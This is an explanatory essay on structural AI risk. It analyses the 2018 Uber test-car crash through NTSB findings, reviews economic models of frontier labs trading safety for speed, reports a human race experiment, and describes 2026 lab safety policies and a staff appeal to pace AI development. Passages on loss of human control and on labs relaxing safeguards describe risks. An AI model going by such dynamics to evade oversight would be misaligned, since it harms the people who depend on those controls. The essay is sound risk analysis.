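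With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. From 43 mph, a car braking steadily at that rate needs about 27 metres to stop, and Herzberg was roughly 22 metres away. Uber also made the software wait one second before emergency braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, the software could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

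The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision, possibly influenced by drugs, to cross where she did.

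Investigators traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division. The unit's head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

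In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. If two people each look away 34 per cent of the time, independently, both are looking away only about 12 per cent of the time. A second operator might have helped less than this suggests, because they had a laptop to attend to, or more, because few people would watch television at the wheel beside a colleague.

### Evidence of career and market pressure

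In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to save her, but engineers had deliberately turned the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

The NTSB's evidence supports only part of this. The car had two braking systems, and the companies gave different reasons for restricting them. Uber and Volvo said Volvo's system had to be off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber said it had added the one-second wait to its own system because false alarms would cause needless, extreme manoeuvres. This matches the worry about oversensitive braking, but that worry need not come from vanity or competition.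 Sudden braking makes rear-end collisions more likely, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind.

None of the NTSB's 19 findings concerns careers, the chief executive or rival companies, so the investigation does not support the account of the engineers' motives. The findings do not refute it either, because the technical explanations came from the companies under investigation, and few engineers would volunteer that they had cut corners to save their jobs.

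The clearest commercial motive in the NTSB's evidence is for Uber's decision to use one operator per car instead of two. Uber told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Competition did not force every company to make the same choice, since Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two people per car. Perhaps Uber's unit was under more pressure because it feared closure. If so, much of the pressure came from within the company, and its chief executive could have relieved it.

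### What the structural perspective adds

Someone who concludes that the software failed will repair it, as Uber did. By December 2018, its system kept a record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer waited before braking. Uber had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

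A structural analyst would ask what the operator's job was like, because blaming and replacing her would leave the next operator with the same job. That person would also sit alone at night watching a machine that seldom needed help. The NTSB cites a large body of research showing that people do this badly, and they become less watchful as the automation becomes more reliable. The structural account rests on the assumption that one agent's behaviour makes little difference. This is wrong for the few seconds before the crash, when one attentive person could probably have saved Herzberg, but it is more plausible for the whole test programme, which employed 254 operators in Tempe.

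The same reasoning applies to companies. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state did not change its rules. In November 2019, another developer could still test there exactly as Uber had, without submitting an application, as long as someone sat in the car. The federal road safety agency asked developers only for voluntary safety reports. It had received 16, although 62 companies held permits to test in California alone.

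The NTSB recommended that the agency make the reports compulsory and evaluate them, and that states approve a safety plan before issuing a permit. These common rules would bind every developer, so a company that paid for a second operator would not fall behind one that saved the money. Rules can also create bad incentives. California required developers to report how often their systems handed back control, and critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the car keep driving itself in riskier conditions. Pennsylvania had more success with a voluntary permit, which all six developers testing there obtained because it served as a mark of the state's approval.

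### Why the crash falls outside the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis has no place for the crash, because no plausible number of test-car collisions would add up to civilizational devastation.

The limit is sensible for Bostrom's purposes, since a road death calls for nothing like the policing and global governance he considers. Arizona already had the authority to regulate Uber and had chosen to use little of it. Society could also learn from the crash. Investigators published their findings, Uber changed its cars, and Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance partly in response.

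The vulnerable world hypothesis leaves out small disasters, which is a gap if someone uses it as a general guide to the dangers of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that Uber's engineers accepted a known danger under pressure from rivals, as the leaders do on a far larger scale in Bostrom's variation on the Manhattan Project. Small disasters leave survivors who can study how people came to accept the risk, so an analyst who ignores these disasters loses most of the available evidence about such choices. That evidence may not apply fully to larger disasters, because people may be more cautious when far more is at stake, or may face much stronger pressure.

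### Known risks and the word "accident"

A sceptic may suspect that structure can explain anything if it can help to explain both a world war and a car crash. Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, replies that structure is a perspective and not a fixed list of risks. An analyst can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. Because these questions can have wrong answers, the perspective is less vague than the label "structural risk". For the Tempe crash, an analyst could ask whether Uber would have kept the second operator if it had faced no rivals, though the available evidence does not settle this.

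Researchers also disagree about what to call a harm that nobody wanted but somebody could foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when their designers specify the wrong objective. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger accepts that the word was useful there for showing that AI can do harm even when nobody intends it, but he objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. To him, "accident" suggests an effect that nobody could predict, and "misuse" suggests that someone set out to do harm. He expects most of the danger to come from people who knowingly accept a risk to everyone for a large personal benefit, which makes it a risk externality.

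Several researchers who replied to Krueger understand the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associates industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Steven Byrnes points out that a driver who shuts his eyes for a dare and hits a shop has had an accident and is still to blame. Rohin Shah thinks "structural" is the word that excuses people, because it implies that no particular person or organization was at fault, whereas everyone blames Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger conceded this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful.

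The Uber crash partly supports both men. Uber weighed emergency braking against false alarms, so it could have foreseen the danger of holding back the brakes. But explaining the crash entirely by market pressure would excuse Uber, even though a competitor kept two people in each car.

Legal categories allow finer distinctions. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance that one should have known about) and accident. The decision to delay braking may be closer to recklessness. Uber's failure to see how inattentive its operators would become looks more like negligence, especially after it had caught 18 of them using phones. The NTSB does not rule on liability, and these classifications are only illustrations, but they show that one crash can involve several degrees of fault.

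Another comment objected to Clarke calling the crash an accident. Clarke replied that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of the three. One could call a risk structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives, but he doubts that "mostly" has a clear meaning. At Tempe, the operator knowingly broke a rule without wishing anyone harm, Uber lacked people trained in safety management, and halving the crews let it run more test cars. Each of these facts suggests a different remedy, and none of the remedies makes the others unnecessary.

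### From a perspective to a leftover category

Other writers nevertheless treated the perspective as a category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) calls a single problem "a current structural risk", but also describes structure as a perspective that shows how risks depend on one another.

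The most detailed scheme comes from Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, who defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system. He sorts them into three categories:

- Antecedent structural causes are social conditions that lead to a danger from AI, such as a race that prompts a company to release an untested model.
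- Antecedent AI system causes are AI systems that lead to a further danger, such as a model that helps someone to design a biological weapon.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which the two reinforce each other, such as distrust between states that speeds up the automation of weapons, which deepens the distrust.

The first two categories follow Clarke's distinction between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI makes worse. Kilian added feedback loops because he considers them especially dangerous. The scheme helps analysts trace causes in both directions. Uber's decision to run more cars with fewer people, for example, would be an antecedent structural cause. The scheme is less useful for separating structural risks from other kinds. The biological weapon is also plainly misuse. Kilian also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, though he calls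 structural risk a distinct category.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose authors include Shah and Dafoe, uses a narrower category of structural risk, which it defines in two ways. Its summary defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or making one system safer would not have prevented. By that definition, the Uber crash was not structural, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it.

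The paper later describes structural risks as harms that nobody intends and whose causes last long enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. Whether there was plenty of time to prevent the Uber crash depends on which cause one considers. The software's confusion lasted less than six seconds, but Uber had been testing with one operator per car for about five months, and Arizona had allowed such tests without an application since 2015.

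The crash fits more easily among what Google DeepMind's paper calls mistakes, in which a system causes harm through a short series of actions without knowing that it will. The paper recommends ordinary safety engineering to prevent them, including thorough testing, gradual deployment and independent checks on a system's actions. This is good advice, but Uber could have followed it in 2018 and did not. The paper recognizes this difficulty in one setting, warning that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk of a disastrous mistake.

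They also have a reasonable defence for setting structural risks aside. They group dangers by the kind of remedy a developer can apply, though they say the groups overlap, and they note that structural problems often need new norms or institutions that no developer can supply. Better technical methods could still help, for instance by letting regulators require models to follow rules that are hard to specify exactly.

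Treating the remaining risks as a separate subject causes problems. Google DeepMind's examples of structural risk include AI companions that displace friendships, a gradual loss of human control, more durable dictatorships and the possible consciousness of AI systems. These have no common remedy, so it is easy to postpone dealing with any of them. Readers also overlook the incentives behind mistakes and misuse, because those incentives seem to belong to the group of risks that someone else will study. Even *Misalignment or misuse?*, which calls good governance essential, leaves social factors to its closing discussion.

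Uber and Volvo fixed the conflict between their radars within nine months of the crash. An engineer who classifies the crash as a mistake can learn from it to keep a second braking system running. But anyone who treats structural risk as a separate category can study that mistake without asking why Uber tested at 45 mph before fixing the conflict, which is a question about budgets, careers and Arizona's rules.

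## Mathematical models of a race between AI developers

In a mathematical model, economists can change how dangerous a technology is while keeping the incentives the same, or the reverse. Nobody can do this with a real case, for example by rerunning Uber's test programme without rivals to see whether the company would have kept its second operator. Several economists have recently built such models of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, so the models are more useful for showing which assumption leads to which conclusion than for forecasting.

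### Three labs with a stake of 100

Suppose three labs each hold a stake worth 100, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three stakes. A lab that speeds up takes 2.5 from each of its two rivals and adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If one lab speeds up alone, it has 105 and a 97 per cent chance of keeping it, which is worth about 102 on average, more than the 100 it started with. Speeding up is also the better choice if the other two labs have already done so. A lab that held back would have 95 and a 94 per cent chance of keeping it, worth about 89, while a lab that joined in would have 100 and a 91 per cent chance of keeping it, worth 91. So all three speed up, their gains cancel, and each loses about 9 on average.

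A change in either the technology or the structure could stop this race. If the technology changed so that each lab's extra speed added 6 points of risk, speeding up alone would be worth 105 × 0.94, or about 99, and the labs would not speed up. The same would happen if the structure changed so that a lab could win only 2 from its rivals, perhaps because customers readily switched to a later product. Speeding up alone would then be worth 102 × 0.97, which is also about 99.

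Charging labs for the risk they impose on others would also end the race. Each lab counts the 3 points of risk to its own stake and ignores the 3 points it imposes on each of the other two. If it had to compensate them, it would lose about 9 in all for a gain of 5. The race therefore depends on both the prize and the externality. It makes little sense to ask what share of the race each one causes, because removing either ends it completely.

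### Skimping on safety to finish first

Later authors usually start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published in a journal in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

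Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s*, and *e* measures how much the team cares about who built it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *se*/µ = 1/*n*. Safety is then µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is above 1, safety is complete.

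In this formula, µ describes the technology by measuring how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The number of teams and their enmity describe the structure. Doubling µ has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams or halving their enmity, so neither technology nor structure takes priority in the formula. However, Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, except by favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They see more scope for merging teams and building trust between them.

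What the teams know about one another also matters. For µ = 1.5, the formulas for the different cases give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few when a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks and the strong ones can be more careful. In that case, adding teams can even make the outcome safer if skill matters enough, because a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

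The model does not represent time. Each team chooses once, so it cannot respond if a rival slows down, and it cannot make its AI safer by taking longer to develop it.

A more recent model, presented in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), replaces the abstract choice of safety with a budget. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the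 critical size.

### A hazard, a prize and an externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) is the fullest attempt to separate the causes of racing. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

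The danger at any moment follows this equation:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the monthly danger of using a model of the current capability. The second term, *k* × speed, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with the pace of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance.

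Delay therefore gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to *h* for more months. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Whether safety research can teach anything depends on the technology, and if it can't, no reform of the labs' incentives could make delay worthwhile.

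The prize is commercial leadership. A lab that arrives after *T* months wins it with a probability proportional to e^(−κ*T*), where κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. The prize is worth as much as everything else the three labs own combined, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of it.

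The risk externality arises because each lab produces a third of the total hazard. A lab that slows down alone bears the full loss from its delay but removes only its own third of the hazard.

To compare these forces, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the labs accept the month if it removes at least 0.0025, just enough to compensate them for receiving their money later. A lab that acts alone, with no prize at stake, counts only a third of the reduction and so requires 0.0075. Competition for the prize adds 0.075, because a lab that waits loses some of its chance of winning to its rivals. A competing lab therefore requires a reduction of 0.0825, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule. Each further month of delay removes less hazard, so labs stop slowing down when another month would remove less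 than they require.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for the prize, without the externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality, without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

In all four cases the labs devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety. If a common rule also made every lab devote 25 per cent to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. Even with a research share of 0.06 per cent, each lab would have more computing power for research by month 69 than it had in total at the start. This is because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would give each lab nearly 3,000 times its original stock by then.

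### How much of the race is the prize

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction due to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Ending the contest while keeping the externality lowers the risk by 63 points, which is 91 per cent of the reduction. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then accounts for only the last 39 per cent of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

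The two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. The interaction is milder here than in the example with a stake of 100, where removing either force ends the race. The percentage of the danger attributed to competition therefore depends on which force is removed first, and it means little unless that order is given.

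The model's inputs of 18 months, 75 per cent and three labs come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race rather than predicting one, and calculates how strong the contest would have to be to produce it.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when counted first and 20 per cent when counted second, an average of 44 per cent. A common rule would then lower the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so no value of κ fits. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks below that threshold, at 5 to 10 per cent, though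 Gan argues that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. The model also fails to fit if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

The common rule in the model also maximizes only the labs' joint payoff. That payoff excludes the benefits to customers and the losses that a catastrophe would inflict on everyone outside the industry. A government that weighed those might choose a different pace.

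One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab adopts the share of 0.06 per cent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three labs, which is more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's starting assumption about single agents would suggest. But a voluntary pledge would not hold, because the lab would gain by speeding up again. The lab also cannot count on its rivals to follow, because when the prize is small compared with what each lab holds anyway, a small step of restraint by one makes the others speed up.

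In Gan's model, two racing labs would devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four would devote the maximum of 95 per cent, with an 81 per cent chance. The labs slow to the coordinated pace only if they follow a common rule or if all of them publish every finding immediately, so that none can get ahead.

### When danger discourages racing

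A more dangerous technology can leave everyone safer if the danger deters labs from racing. In the example with a stake of 100, the labs still race if each one's speed adds 4 points of risk, for a total of 12. If each one's speed would add 6 points, none of them races, so they add no risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when this happens between two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* within that range. Only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research do both firms risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

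In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the hazard is constant for as long as a firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth is worth the danger, so steady pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)α = 1 in growth. If the hazard is above 1, slowing down for a while is worth that sacrifice to a firm in the lead, even against a rival that never slows, so permanent racing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

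The appropriate intervention depends on the level of hazard. At an intermediate hazard, both firms would be better off pacing and may race only because each expects the other to. Reassurance helps here, as it did in the example of two governments that each feared a first strike. At a low hazard, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no collective action problem and neither would gain from an agreement to pace. Any objection has to come from people outside the firms who share the danger, and the remedy is a government tax or limit. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and they note that firms that cared about losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

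Faster safety research also favours pacing, because it reduces the extra growth that firms gain by racing. But if the hazard rises steadily with how far firms are ahead of safety research, a race can still be stable even when safety research moves at almost the firms' top speed.

The labs in Gan's model respond to danger in a similar way. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept the same research share, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they speed up by raising that share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. But the labs also speed up when safety research becomes 25 per cent less productive. They raise the share to its maximum, and the risk rises to 89 per cent, because they slow down only when doing so removes enough danger to justify the delay, and here it no longer does.

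The opposite conclusion follows if it cannot. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who must decide whether to deploy AGI first. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy gains a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, both lose *D*. Deploying costs *I*. Going first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and going second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The (1 − π)*D* term appears in both expressions and cancels, so a player deploys as soon as π*V* is greater than *I*.

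If π is one half and *I* is 10, a prize of just over 20 is enough for a rational player to deploy, whether *D* is 100 or a million. But when *D* is 100, deployment loses money on average unless the prize is at least 120. For any prize between 20 and 120, a rational player therefore deploys even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as *D* grows.

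Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state with a secure deterrent avoids a war by waiting. In the race, Tan assumes that the rival is certain to deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting avoids nothing. The whole result depends on this assumption. If one player's waiting led the other to wait too, or gave safety researchers more time, going second would carry less risk than going first and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back once the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that it describes the time before a race begins. That reply is not sufficient, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are already developing AI and can still slow down together.

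Some developers may believe that about their rivals and also think that they themselves are more careful. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. If *D* is 100, going first reduces expected damage by 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it deploys. Sharing the prize would help even here. In the version without this belief, promising the loser 45 per cent of the prize raises the threshold for deploying from 20 to 200.

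These results complicate Bostrom's account of Type-2a vulnerabilities, because more destructive power does not always strengthen the incentive to risk devastation. Developers may hold back if they can all see a danger and can reduce it by waiting. They are more likely to race if the danger looks moderate, if delay does not reduce it, or if they underestimate it. An underestimated danger is similar to the hidden risk in a Type-0 vulnerability, except that a race leaves less time to discover it.

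### Watching a rival

Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on each firm seeing what the other does. Real companies can use a new AI system internally before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of 1 − *g* times the lag's length. If safety research moves at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and the lag is six months, the firm gains three months' work before its rival can react, and the rival cannot undo that lead afterwards.

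Whatever the length of the lag, pacing does not last if the hazard is low and does last if it is high. At an intermediate hazard whose maximum is also low enough, pacing lasts only if the lag does not exceed a certain length. This gives firms a reason to commit to revealing their progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as the research organization METR follow their internal work.

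This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models deal with different information. In the older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so a team that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions. In the newer one, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so a firm that speeds up can expect the other to do the same. A public ranking of models mostly reveals how strong rivals are, while an inspector who confirms that a lab has kept to an agreed pace reveals what that lab is doing. Some measurements will reveal both.

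Faster detection can have drawbacks. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can stop racing but cannot resume. Each suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and a race to disaster are possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision has a reason to let the rival stop first, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops. If detection is faster still, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

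### People playing the race

All these models assume that players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple version of the race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, most of them in complete pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

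A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the game to a setback. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent in each of the other two groups.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found practically no difference (a standardized effect of 0.03). A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The group with a 10 per cent maximum did differ from the others, by a small to moderate effect of about 0.3, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people behaved in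 the first two. In addition, 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a 60 per cent maximum. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. In the most detailed analysis, they were 1.8 times as high for a participant who had just played Safe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice rose by about a third with each step further behind a participant was. This result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves. Among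 participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. All of these findings come from exploratory analyses, and the researchers warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that developers respond to what they see their rivals do, on which Fudenberg and Koh's results depend. But every group faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave with a smaller prize or no rival. The setback also struck only a company that had won or tied, so losing was perfectly safe and the game contained no risk externality. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a follow-up in which language models played the same game and used more extreme strategies than people had. The follow-up also allowed more than two companies to compete, but still only winners could suffer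 a setback. A game in which one company's failure wiped out everyone's earnings would be closer to the danger described in the mathematical models.

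## The frontier labs' race and the 2026 calls to slow it

The economists' models leave out what developers write about one another. The frontier labs have written a good deal about their rivals, first in safety policies that allow for a careless rival and then, in the summer and autumn of 2026, in public appeals to slow down together. These documents let readers compare the explanations of the race with the reasons the labs give.

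### The labs' rules for a careless rival

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes this promise and the worry behind it, that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions.

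OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

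OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but on 1 September it applied the existing version to a new model, Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classifies the model as its first with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

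Anthropic made a similar reservation in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the existing danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

This reasoning about small additions can go wrong when several labs use it. Suppose a careless lab's release creates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four other labs respond by relaxing their safeguards, each adding an independent 1 per cent. Each of the four can truthfully say that it adds little to the existing risk, but together they raise the total to almost 9 per cent. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection, because the company has to consider the overall risk. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, while under the pressure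 that led it to consider relaxing its safeguards.

### The appeals of July and September

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down because AI may soon automate AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

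The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that evening has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the software developer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

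Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. This makes the statement weak evidence of a staff revolt and better evidence that people who run the labs think they cannot change the pace by themselves.

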